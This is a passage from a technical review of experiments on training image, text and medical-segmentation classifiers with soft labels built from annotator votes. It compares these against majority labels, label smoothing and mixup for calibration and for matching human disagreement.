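Peterson and colleagues also compared the networks' confidence on right and wrong answers. Networks trained on soft labels were far less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. This comparison is closer to a test of calibration, but it doesn't establish that the networks were well calibrated, since a network can be less confident in its mistakes and still be too confident overall. Training on soft labels also improved the networks' second guesses and their resistance to images altered to fool them, but neither result measures calibration.

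### Do the labels have to come from people?

Hard labels push a network toward certainty, so any softening might have helped. Peterson and colleagues tested this by taking networks already trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and training them further on the test pictures with several kinds of label.

One alternative was mixup, which blends two training pictures pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion, so a picture that is 70% dog and 30% ship is labeled 70% dog and 30% ship. Another was a category average, which gives every cat picture the same soft label, averaged from all the votes on cat pictures. This keeps the information that people confuse cats with dogs but loses which cats they confuse.

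The table gives the cross-entropy on held-out pictures for two of the eight designs, VGG and DenseNet.

| Labels for further training | VGG, against votes | VGG, against original labels | DenseNet, against votes | DenseNet, against original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Mixup | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Category average | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
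| Soft labels | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Sampled labels | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Networks trained on soft or sampled labels fit the human votes best. Those trained on the category average did worse than either, so the votes on individual pictures added information beyond which categories generally look alike. Averaging the predictions of all eight original networks gave a loss of 0.41, which was lower than any of those networks achieved alone but higher than the loss of the networks trained on votes.

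Soft labels gave no improvement when models were scored against the original labels, and for DenseNet they were slightly worse than hard ones, because scoring against a single accepted answer penalizes any doubt. But their benefit extended beyond scoring against votes. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new photographs with ordinary single labels, soft labels cut DenseNet's loss from 0.51 to 0.40 and VGG's from 0.62 to 0.49.

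### A calibration score can improve without much information

In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) tested how much of the detail in the votes matters. They had 248 people label 1,000 CIFAR-10H pictures, most of them heavily disputed, with about six people judging each picture. Each person gave a top label with a probability, could add a second label with its own probability, and marked any labels they considered definitely wrong.

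The researchers then trained three networks on 7,000 pictures, changing the labels of only 900 and keeping hard labels for the rest. They measured calibration with a variant of ECE that gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, counting the annotators' most popular label as correct.

| Labels on the 900 pictures | Calibration error | Cross-entropy against votes |
|---|---|---|
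| Original hard labels | 0.277 | 2.03 |
| Same probability for every category | 0.203 | 1.60 |
| CIFAR-10H soft labels | 0.201 | 1.33 |
| Stated probabilities from six people | 0.203 | 1.37 |

Uniform labels improved calibration as much as 51 human votes did, even though they contain no information about what a picture shows. The only human information they carried was which pictures were disputed, because the researchers had used the votes to select them. Apparently, learning to be unsure about pictures of that kind was enough for the calibration score. Cross-entropy shows that the uniform labels lacked any hint of what else the picture might be.

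Label smoothing had a slightly lower error on the same calibration measure than sampled CIFAR-10H votes (0.175 compared with 0.194), though the margins of error overlap. Its cross-entropy was worse, at 1.37 compared with 1.29. The comparison also favors smoothing somewhat, because smoothing softened the labels of all 7,000 pictures, while the human votes softened only 900.

Asking people for probabilities required fewer annotators but took more time in total. Collins and colleagues estimate a median of 32 seconds per probability judgment, compared with 1.8 seconds per click in CIFAR-10H. Six probability judgments therefore take about 190 seconds, while 51 clicks take about 90.

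### Measuring ECE directly

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh ran the most direct test of calibration on CIFAR-10H. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, from scratch on 8,000 of the images and tested it on the other 2,000. They repeated this with ten random seeds, which change the starting weights and the split.

| Training labels | Accuracy | ECE | Cross-entropy against votes | Brier score against votes | Entropy correlation |
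|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 85.7% | 0.070 | 0.728 | 0.194 | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.060 | 0.626 | 0.179 | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 0.098 | 0.553 | 0.150 | 0.25 |
| Sampled, redrawn on every pass | 87.0% | 0.019 | 0.505 | 0.155 | 0.39 |
| Soft | 86.9% | 0.019 | 0.510 | 0.155 | 0.39 |

The entropy correlation is high when the network spreads its probability most on the pictures that divided the annotators most.

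Training on soft labels or labels sampled from the votes cut ECE by almost three quarters compared with majority labels. This reduction of about 0.05 is roughly ten times the typical variation between seeds. Soft and sampled labels gave nearly identical results on every measure, as expected from their shared objective.

Label smoothing barely improved ECE and lowered the entropy correlation. It softens every label equally and gives an image of a deer the same probability of being a ship as of being a horse.

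Mixup is harder to judge because it had the highest accuracy and the best Brier score but the worst ECE. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, though mixup may well have made this network underconfident, since it trains on blends and the test pictures are ordinary photographs. Mixup's labels also don't match what people see in the blends. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) showed people blended CIFAR-10 pictures, told them the two categories, and asked for the proportions. People judged one even blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird.

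Even with soft labels, the entropy correlation was a modest 0.39. The network's confidence matched its error rate much better than before, but its predictions of which pictures people would dispute improved only somewhat. The losses suggest why calibration could improve so much more. Annotator disagreement accounts for only 0.154 of the soft-label network's cross-entropy of 0.510. The other 70% comes from the network's failure to predict the votes, and with 8,000 training pictures it makes many mistakes on pictures that people find easy.

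Votes on disputed pictures make a network more realistic about its own mistakes, plausibly because they stop it from lowering its loss indefinitely by becoming more certain. A hard label always rewards a higher probability. With soft labels, even one dissenting vote in 51 limits how high the best probability can be. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) reports that about 64% of CIFAR-10H pictures have at least one dissenting vote. A unanimity filter would keep only pictures without this limit.

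### Shuffled votes and stale votes

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested whether the votes have to belong to the right pictures by moving each picture's whole set of votes to another picture chosen at random, then training on sampled labels as before. This left the total amount of disagreement in the dataset unchanged, but accuracy fell to 12%, close to guessing, and cross-entropy rose to 2.30, the same as for a uniform prediction.

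Shuffling the votes can't show that their spread matters, because it usually changes each picture's most popular label too. Most cat pictures are no longer labeled "cat", so any network would fail. A better test would swap votes only between pictures with the same majority label. Peterson and colleagues' category average comes close to that, and it raised VGG's loss against the votes from 0.34 to 0.42. So knowing which pictures are ambiguous helps, but much less than the drop to 12% might suggest.

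The shuffled network also had an ECE of 0.029, less than half that of the majority-label network. It had learned almost nothing, but its ECE was low because its low confidence matched its low accuracy.

Cross-entropy got worse the longer sampled labels were kept fixed. It rose from 0.503 when labels were redrawn on every pass to 0.546 when they were redrawn every 5 passes and 0.605 when they were redrawn every 10, with an increase at each step for all five seeds. Someone who has the individual votes should therefore keep them all and redraw labels throughout training.

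### How many votes are enough?

Few datasets have 51 votes per example. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh simulated smaller panels by drawing 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per picture from the full distribution, training on those, and scoring the network against all the votes. They also tried multipass, which goes through a picture's votes one at a time in a fixed shuffled order and starts over after the last one.

| Votes per picture | Soft labels | Sampled labels | Multipass |
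|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

These cross-entropies are all well below the 0.728 for majority labels. With only five votes per picture, sampled labels give about three quarters of the improvement that the full set gives. That is encouraging for ordinary datasets, which often have three to five votes per example, of which only the majority label is kept.

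Sampled labels and multipass beat soft labels at every panel size. Their advantage was largest on images where the small panel's votes were unrepresentative of the full panel's. A soft label built from five votes is a fixed, partly wrong target that a network can learn exactly. Training on the votes one at a time seems to make a small panel's sampling errors harder to learn.

The evidence for this last advantage is weaker than it looks in the table. Each figure averages only five seeds, and none of the differences remains statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The soft-label loss also rose between 25 and 50 votes, which more information shouldn't cause, so differences of two or three hundredths could be chance. Real small panels may also behave differently from random samples from a large one.

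### Softer labels or corrected labels?

Peterson and colleagues compared soft labels with CIFAR-10's original labels, some of which may have been wrong. Collecting 51 votes on a picture can reveal such errors, so a network trained on the votes might do better simply because it had fewer wrong labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) designed their study, *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, to separate the effect of soft labels from the effect of corrected ones.

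The researchers picked easy, hard and ambiguous images of digits from two datasets. About 3,000 came from MNIST, where the label is the digit the writer meant to write, so a shape that most people read as a 1 can be labeled 7. About 2,500 came from Ambiguous-MNIST, where one neural network generates shapes partway between two digits and another supplies the label probabilities.

For each image, annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. "Unsure" counted half as much as "yes" in the soft labels described here. The study had 480 annotators, and an average of six judged each image. The annotators agreed completely on 60% of the MNIST images and 19% of the generated ones. Their most common answer differed from the original label on about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the generated ones.

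Pavlovic and colleagues then trained small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. The majority labels correct errors in the original labels, and the soft labels add the spread of the votes. The table gives the KL divergence of LeNet's predictions from the annotators' votes. LeNet, an early convolutional network, was the most capable of the three networks they tested.

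| Training labels | MNIST, unanimous | MNIST, disputed | Generated, unanimous | Generated, disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.178 | 2.214 | 0.529 | 1.612 |
| New majority | 0.175 | 1.661 | 0.266 | 0.905 |
| New soft | 0.181 | 0.669 | 0.262 | 0.479 |

On disputed images, correcting the labels accounts for about a third of the total improvement on MNIST and about three fifths on the generated digits, and training on the spread of the votes accounts for the rest. Comparing soft labels with the original labels can therefore greatly overstate the benefit of softness, especially where the original labels are poor. This concern applies to Peterson and colleagues' figures but not to Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's, because their majority labels came from the same votes as their soft labels.

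On unanimous images, LeNet did equally well with majority and soft labels. A researcher who tested only on those images would have missed the calibration benefit of soft labels, as the arithmetic of filtering predicts. The two simpler networks did gain from soft labels on the unanimous generated digits, so such a test doesn't always hide the benefit completely.

The networks' confidence during training followed the same pattern. On MNIST, soft labels lowered LeNet's confidence mainly on images that people disagreed about. Near the end of training, it gave the majority label of these disputed images an average probability of 0.96 when trained on majority labels and 0.79 when trained on soft labels. On unanimous images, the averages were 0.99 and 0.96.

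Accuracy improved less than calibration did. On disputed MNIST images, correcting the labels lowered LeNet's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and softening them raised it by 2.9 points. On disputed generated digits, each step raised accuracy by 4.4 points.

### Soft labels from a model

Human votes cost money, but a model can supply the probabilities instead. The generated digits came with soft labels from a model, so Pavlovic and colleagues could compare those labels with what people saw.

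LeNet learned the model-generated labels easily and agreed with them on 88% of the disputed test images, but it agreed with the human majority on only 56%. Training on human soft labels raised that to 65%. In the KL table, the "original" row for generated digits is the network trained on the model-generated soft labels. On disputed images, its divergence from people was more than three times that of the network trained on human soft labels. It also did worse than the network trained on hard labels from the human majority, so soft labels with the wrong uncertainty can evidently be worse than correct hard labels.

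The researchers also checked whether the networks were less confident on images that more annotators had marked "unsure". For a network with two hidden layers, the correlation was −0.72 after training on human soft labels, −0.38 after majority labels and −0.10 after synthetic labels. The synthetic labels contained plenty of uncertainty, but it was almost unrelated to people's uncertainty.

This result covers one way of generating images and labels, using networks far weaker than current ones. A better model might be able to predict human disagreement, but the result shows that such predictions need checking against real votes. Six votes per image were enough to expose the problem here.

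### Unanimity among people and among networks

Singh and Pakrashi tested whether networks trained on CIFAR-10's single labels are uncertain about the pictures people disagree on. They fine-tuned eight networks and compared their predictions with the CIFAR-10H votes. The annotators were unanimous on 35.7% of the pictures, while the networks all predicted the same category on 83.5%. On half of all the pictures, the networks' predictions matched but the annotators disagreed.

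These percentages exaggerate the contrast because they compare 51 people with eight networks. If every annotator accidentally clicked the wrong label on 2% of pictures, 51 people would be unanimous on 0.98⁵¹, or 36%, of the pictures, and eight people on 0.98⁸, or 85%. Accidental clicks alone could produce almost exactly the reported gap. Cheng and colleagues reported higher unanimity for the same votes, more than 80%, because their yes/no questions leave fewer ways to disagree.

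The correlations are better evidence. Across the eight networks, the correlation between prediction entropy and vote entropy ranged from 0.24 to 0.35, close to the 0.29 that Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found for majority labels. On FER+, a set of faces with up to ten votes each on the emotion shown, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.55. Networks trained on hard labels therefore pick up a little of the disagreement from the pictures themselves.

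### The missing experiment

All of these experiments kept every image and changed the labels, so none trained a network only on images that people agreed about. Pavlovic and colleagues separated unanimous from disputed images, but only to score the networks. The results are therefore direct evidence about reducing votes to a majority label, but only indirect evidence about agreement filtering.

A realistic filter would also remove fewer pictures than the 35.7% figure implies. Collins, Bhatt and Weller report that CIFAR-10H annotators matched the original label about 95% of the time on average. At that rate, a filter that required five votes to agree would keep at least 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the pictures. The pictures it removed would come mainly from the disputed 30%, where a model can learn the most from soft labels.

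People disagree about CIFAR-10H pictures mostly because the pictures are too small to see clearly, so a sharper photograph would usually resolve the disagreement. Tao and colleagues and *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) both test corrections applied after training on these votes and on ChaosNLI, where a clearer view of the sentence wouldn't help. The networks trained on CIFAR-10H were also small. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh used one network design on 8,000 pictures, and Pavlovic and colleagues deliberately chose networks too limited to memorize much. A large pretrained model makes fewer mistakes of its own, so soft labels would have less overconfidence from those mistakes to correct, and a larger share of the remaining calibration error would come from disagreement between people.

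## Do soft labels improve calibration for text and medical images?

Soft labels generally help models match annotators' votes on text too, although the gains are often smaller than on photographs. In medical imaging, the results depend heavily on how the votes are used in training.

### Natural language inference

In *Embracing Ambiguity*, Meissner, Thumwanit and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of soft labels on sentence pairs. They first trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on ordinary hard labels. They then trained one copy further on the distribution of five votes for each of about 36,000 pairs, and another on hard labels for the same pairs. They scored both copies against the 100 votes per pair in ChaosNLI, using a measure related to the KL divergence. The soft-label copy had the lower divergence on pairs from both source benchmarks (0.189 compared with 0.231, and 0.262 compared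 with 0.302). The hard-label copy is an important control because nearly half of the total improvement on the second benchmark came from the extra training alone.

In *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared text and photographs using the same method. They used large pretrained models to turn each example into a list of numbers, then trained only a small network on those numbers, with either majority or soft labels. Their data were ChaosNLI, 1,103 CIFAR-10H photographs chosen to include many disputed ones, and POPQUORN, 3,700 texts each rated by about seven people on a five-level politeness scale. The table shows averages over ten seeds.

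| Dataset | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels | Reduction | Entropy correlation, majority | Entropy correlation, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| POPQUORN | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10H, many disputed | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% | 0.35 | 0.49 |

The three reductions in KL divergence average about 20%. Singh and colleagues give the average as 32%, but that is the figure for the photographs alone.

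On POPQUORN, accuracy was 52% with either kind of label, so the improvement came from better probabilities. On ChaosNLI, soft labels also raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3%, which probably explains some of the lower divergence. The soft-label model was still far from matching the annotators. Its divergence was 0.319, compared with about 0.45 for giving all three labels the same probability on these pairs. The small network could not change its input features, which may have limited how much it could learn from any labels.

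### Can label smoothing do the same job for free?

Label smoothing requires no extra votes, so soft labels are worth collecting the extra votes for only if they work better. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, compared the two on ChaosNLI, using five strengths of smoothing. The study fine-tuned all 86 million parameters of DeBERTa, a language model already trained on inference data, on 2,179 pairs and tested it on 467 others. A smoothing strength of 0.3 spreads 30% of the probability equally across the three labels, which makes every target 80/10/10. A strength of 0.5 makes every target about 67/17/17.

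| Training labels | ECE against majority | KL from votes | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.036 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothing, 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.182 | 0.487 |
| Smoothing, 0.2 | 0.077 | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Smoothing, 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Smoothing, 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| Soft | 0.098 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Training on majority labels gives the lowest ECE because ECE here is measured against the majority label. Measured by KL divergence from the votes, label smoothing at 0.2 gives more than half the improvement of soft labels, at no cost. But no amount of smoothing clearly improves the entropy correlation.

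Kohli also divided the test pairs into thirds by how much the annotators disagreed. The table gives the KL divergence for each third.

| Training labels | Least disputed | Middle | Most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothing, 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothing, 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Soft | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Strong smoothing beats soft labels on the most disputed pairs but does much worse on the least disputed ones, because its fixed target resembles the votes on a disputed pair. If annotators split 62/25/13, a model that has learned to predict the smoothed target of 67/17/17 has a KL divergence of only 0.02 from their votes. If they split 98/2/0, the same prediction has a divergence of 0.34. A flat prediction is also penalized less when the model picks the wrong label, which happens more often on disputed pairs. A soft-label model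 has to predict from the sentences how divided annotators will be, and its mistakes can make it worse than a fixed guess that suits the hardest cases.

This comparison probably makes smoothing look better than it would on an ordinary dataset, because ChaosNLI consists mostly of disputed pairs. Ordinary datasets contain many more clear pairs, and strong smoothing does the most harm on those.

Soft labels kept their advantage over smoothing when Kohli trained on the votes of 80 annotators and scored against the other 20. The KL divergence was 0.171 for soft labels and 0.212 for the best smoothing. The advantage also held with RoBERTa, a larger model, where the entropy correlation was 0.615 for soft labels and at most 0.366 for smoothing.

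### How many annotators each measure needs

Kohli also drew smaller panels from the 100 votes, as Gheibi and Ghazizadeh did for CIFAR-10H, and retrained the model on their votes. The table shows how much of the improvement from majority labels to 100-vote soft labels was achieved with each panel size.

| Annotators per pair | KL improvement | Entropy correlation improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
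| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

About ten annotators are enough for most of the improvement in KL divergence, while the entropy correlation needs between 20 and 50. KL divergence depends mostly on the probability of the most popular label, which a few votes estimate fairly well, but entropy depends on the whole split, including the small shares. With three votes, a pair on which people split 80/20 looks unanimous 52% of the time, and a 60/40 pair does 28% of the time. The entropy of three votes had a correlation of 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, compared with 0.74 for ten votes and 0.85 for twenty.

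A company that wants to show users realistic probabilities could therefore manage with the three to five votes per example that many datasets already have. A company that wants its classifier to pass disputed cases to a person needs more votes, because the classifier has to rank the cases correctly.

Adding a fraction of an imaginary vote to every label also helps when the panel of annotators is small. If ten annotators all choose entailment, adding a third of a vote to each label changes the target from 100/0/0 to about 94/3/3. With ten annotators, this closed 99% of the gap in KL divergence but made no clear difference to the entropy correlation.

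Kohli repeated the experiment on DICES-990, a set of 990 chatbot conversations, with at least 58 people rating each conversation as safe or unsafe. Three annotators gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence and 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation, much like the results on the sentence pairs. In the main experiment, the smaller panels supplied only the training labels, and Kohli used all 100 votes to decide when to stop training. Someone with only three votes per pair might do somewhat worse. The study also kept the number of pairs fixed, so it doesn't show whether a dataset builder should buy more votes or more examples.

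### Hate speech and rating scales

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts in HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on nearly half of the training posts. On 43% of the disputed test posts, the only disagreement was between "hate speech" and "offensive".

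The annotators had also marked the words that justified their labels. On these boundary posts, pairs who chose different labels had an average overlap of 0.59 in the words they marked, where 1 means identical words, compared with 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label. This is consistent with annotators reading the post the same way but setting different thresholds for hate, which would make their split a reasonable training target.

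Muhumuza and colleagues trained three versions of BERT. One learned from majority labels and one from soft labels. The third had a separate output layer for each of 106 annotators and averaged the layers' predictions.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Layer per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts with the majority label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
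| Average confidence when wrong on a boundary post | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Soft labels slightly lowered the model's confidence in its boundary errors and barely changed its accuracy. The separate layers lowered that confidence much further, to 0.495, but the model with those layers was right on only a quarter of the disputed offensive posts, worse than picking one of the three labels at random.

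As in the CIFAR-10H experiments, lower confidence in wrong answers doesn't show that a model is well calibrated. Training on majority labels produced the most confident errors, but 0.495 isn't necessarily the right level of confidence.

Muhumuza and colleagues argue that changes to training can't recover accuracy on disputed posts and that dataset builders need to change how they collect labels. But part of the low accuracy may come from having only three votes per post. When 60% of people favor one of two labels, that label wins only 60% of 2–1 votes, so a model that always picked the more popular label would match about 60% of the majority labels on such posts. The majority-label and soft-label models matched 59.5% and 60.5% on the boundary posts, so they may have had little room to improve.

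One suggestion is to replace the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a scale of harm, for example from 1 to 5. Averaging these graded (Likert) ratings can still hide disagreement. Ratings of 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and of 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 have the same average, although the first group of raters agrees completely and the second is sharply divided. Turning the ratings into a yes or no loses even more information. *Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration* (2026) reports that models trained on the full distribution of ratings were better calibrated on several subjective tasks than models trained on averages or categories. They also predicted as well or better and needed much less correction after training.

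### Models can rank disputes correctly and still be overconfident

Networks trained on CIFAR-10's hard labels picked up a little of the human disagreement, and text classifiers can do the same. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on three collections of social media posts rated for offensiveness or hate speech in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*. The classifiers saw only one aggregated label per post, not how the annotators had split, yet they tended to give that label a lower probability on posts that divided the annotators, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.45.

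This can happen because borderline posts resemble one another but end up with different majority labels, which pulls the model's prediction toward the middle.

However, the correlations partly reflect the model's mistakes. Anand and colleagues define confidence as the average probability the model gives the aggregated label during training. If most annotators chose "not offensive" and the model gives "offensive" 95%, its confidence by this definition is 5%, even though it is nearly certain. In a task with two labels, any value below 50% means that the model gave the other label a higher probability on average. Disputed posts could therefore score low because the model is often wrong about them, not because it is unsure.

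Entropy avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which label comes first. Kohli's majority-label model still had an entropy correlation of 0.487, so some of the tracking is real.

A correlation can be high even when every probability is too extreme. Suppose the majority label's share of annotator votes is 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on four posts, and a model gives those labels probabilities of 77%, 93%, 98.5% and 99.9%. These probabilities are the targets that unanimity filtering with three annotators would produce. The model ranks the posts correctly, and the correlation is 0.92. But its average confidence is 92% and the average share is 75%, so it is overconfident by 17 percentage points.

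To separate these two qualities, Kohli calculated the Brier score against the votes and split it into parts, including reliability and resolution. Reliability measures the gap between the model's probabilities and the average vote shares in groups of similar predictions, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the average vote shares differ between those groups, so higher is better.

| Training labels | Reliability | Resolution |
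|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.033 | 0.160 |
| Smoothing, 0.3 | 0.012 | 0.161 |
| Soft | 0.005 | 0.171 |

Soft labels improved reliability by 0.028 and resolution by 0.011, so almost three quarters of the gain came from correcting the level of the probabilities. Smoothing made much of the same correction but barely changed resolution. A model can also improve its resolution by recognizing which label is popular, and it can learn this well from majority labels, which may be why the differences in the resolution column are small.

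Wang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Capture Human Disagreement Distributions by Calibrated Networks for Natural Language Inference* that a model captures human disagreement as long as its probabilities match how often it is correct, which would make soft labels unnecessary. Kohli's results count against a strong version of this claim. The majority-label model was well calibrated in the usual sense, with an ECE of 0.036 against the majority, but its predictions were much further from the votes than the soft-label model's. Label smoothing didn't close the gap either, even with a fitted temperature, and the best smoothed model still had a divergence of 0.161 and an entropy correlation of 0.494.

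### When soft labels don't help

Soft labels depend on the quality of the votes. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) compared many training methods on six datasets of text and images. It scored the models against reference labels, with measures such as accuracy, and against the annotators' votes, with measures such as cross-entropy and entropy correlation.

When models were scored against the reference labels, training on soft labels beat training on hard labels made from the same votes on three of the six datasets and roughly tied on the other three. The ties were all on yes/no tasks, which had the most divided raw votes. Uma and colleagues suggest that a model for a yes/no task may do better by committing to an answer when accuracy is the goal. When models were scored against the votes instead, soft labels usually did better even on these tasks.

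The clearest gains came from large datasets with many votes per example from reliable annotators, such as CIFAR-10H. One of the ties came from a task in which annotators decided whether a phrase referred to something already mentioned in the text. A method that estimates each annotator's reliability recovered 98% of the reference labels there, compared with 89% for the majority vote, which suggests that much of the disagreement was error. None of the training methods predicted well which phrases would divide the annotators, as one would expect if carelessness caused the disagreement, because careless mistakes can't be predicted from the text.

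LabelMe, a set of photographs of places, has a different problem. Its categories overlap, and each photograph has only 2.5 votes on average. In one example, the reference label is "inside city", but two of the three annotators chose "tall building", which is also correct. When scored against the reference labels, models trained on those labels were more than ten percentage points more accurate than models trained on soft labels. When Uma and colleagues scored the models against the annotators' votes instead, those trained on soft labels did much better than those trained on reference labels.

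Small panels can also miss the right answer. In a part-of-speech task, two of five annotators labeled a word as an adposition, and the other three chose noun, pronoun and adjective. The expert label, "determiner", received no votes, so a soft label made from the vote shares would teach the model to give it a probability of zero. Uma and colleagues got better results on datasets with low agreement by applying a softmax to the vote counts, which gave each label without votes about 4% in this example. Kohli's imaginary votes solve the same problem with a smaller adjustment.

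### Several doctors, one scan

Doctors often disagree about where a tumor or lesion ends. A segmentation model gives each pixel a probability of belonging to the tumor or lesion, and a calibrated model should be less certain along edges that doctors draw differently.

In an earlier study, *Label fusion and training methods for reliable representation of inter-rater uncertainty*, Lemay, Gros and colleagues (2022) trained models on spinal cord scans outlined by four experts each and brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis outlined by seven. Conventional training, which turns the outlines into hard yes/no labels for each pixel, made the models overconfident. Averaging the outlines into soft labels and training with a method designed for such labels made them underconfident.

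In *Multi-Rater Calibrated Segmentation Models*, Riera-Marín, García López and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison on four tasks: outlining cancer in colon tissue, the optic disc, the optic cup inside it, and lung damage after COVID-19. Each image had three outlines for the lung task and seven for the others. They measured ECE against every rater's label, which corresponds to calibration against a randomly chosen rater. The table shows ECE multiplied by 100.

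| Training labels | Colon cancer | Optic disc | Optic cup | Lung damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the raters (a majority label) | 5.68 | 3.53 | 13.29 | 6.19 |
| Average of the raters (a soft label) | 9.23 | 6.00 | 20.39 | 5.69 |
| One rater, redrawn during training (a sampled label) | 3.39 | 3.41 | 12.01 | 5.17 |
| Number of raters who marked the pixel | 2.41 | 1.09 | 6.67 | 1.48 |

Plain soft labels did worse than majority labels on three of the four tasks, while sampled labels did better than majority labels on all four, though the difference for the optic disc is tiny. Riera-Marín and colleagues say soft labels failed because too much averaging blurred the predictions and made them underconfident. If the models were trained with cross-entropy, averaging can't be the whole explanation, because soft and sampled labels then have the same expected loss. The two also gave nearly identical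 results on CIFAR-10H. Another part of the training, such as the loss function or when training stopped, probably contributed.

The best method treats agreement as a scale. With seven raters, the model predicts how many of them marked a pixel, from 0 to 7, and its loss grows with the distance from the true count. If five raters marked the pixel, the loss is 0.125 for a confident prediction of four and 0.625 for a confident prediction of zero. Ordinary cross-entropy over the eight possible counts would give both mistakes the same loss.

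The method gets a single probability for each pixel by adding up the predicted chances of all counts that make a majority. The result is the chance that most raters would mark the pixel, but the calibration measure compares it with the share of raters who did. If the model correctly predicts with certainty that five of seven raters will mark a pixel, its output is 100%, but the share is 71%. The method still achieved the lowest error, possibly because raters agree on most pixels and because the model is often unsure of the count. Dividing the expected count by the number of raters would match the measure more closely.

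The count method improved calibration but hardly changed how well the models separated the marked areas from the background. On a standard measure of this separation, where 100 is perfect, it scored between 92.6 and 99.2 on the four tasks, compared with 90.8 to 99.1 for majority labels. The study's margins of error come from resampling the test images, so they don't include variation from retraining the models.

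Another option is to model each doctor separately. Grove, Botros and colleagues (2026), in *More is more*, did this for Barrett's esophagus, a change in the esophageal lining that can lead to cancer. Pathologists often grade it differently, so the model predicts how individual pathologists would grade a tissue slide and combines the predictions into a virtual panel. This improved grading and calibration compared with training on a single consensus label, and including all the pathologists worked best. Predicting each annotator's labels separately had reduced accuracy on HateXplain's disputed posts, but that model had to learn the habits of 106 crowdworkers, some from as few as 50 posts.

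## What happens when disputed examples are removed from the training data?

Agreement filtering removes the disputed examples that soft-label training keeps, and in theory this removal should make a model overconfident. Far fewer experiments have tested removal than relabeling, and most of the removal experiments measured only accuracy.

### An overconfident model trained on filtered data

Li and Michael (2022) ran the closest test with human labels in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*. They studied Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a set of about 163,000 sentence pairs. Annotators wrote the pairs to fool a language model, and the dataset's builders kept a pair only if several other people agreed on the label.

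Searching for pairs that fool a model tends to turn up ambiguous ones, because a model's loss can be high either when it is wrong or when people disagree. The agreement filter is meant to remove ambiguous pairs, but Li and Michael suspected that it removes too many. It may also drop pairs on which people disagree and the model is nearly certain, and those are the pairs that could teach a model to be less certain.

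Researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on three training sets: about 943,000 ordinary pairs from the benchmarks SNLI and MultiNLI, the ANLI pairs, and the two combined. They then tested all three models on 3,113 ChaosNLI pairs.

The three models had similar accuracy at every level of human agreement, against both the most popular label and a random annotator's label. On the most disputed pairs, all three were close to chance, which left little room for a difference.

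The models did differ in confidence, which Li and Michael measured with perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of labels a model is still choosing between, so it is 1 when the model is certain and 2 when it is evenly split between two labels. The ANLI-only model had a perplexity near 1 on many more pairs than the other two, and its perplexity rose less as the annotators became more divided. Its KL divergence from the annotators' votes was much higher overall and grew fastest on ambiguous pairs. When it gave its answer a probability above 80%, it was significantly worse calibrated against a random annotator on the SNLI pairs. On the MultiNLI pairs, the difference was borderline and appeared only at the highest confidence.

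The model trained on everything together didn't have this problem, although all three models were overconfident to some degree.

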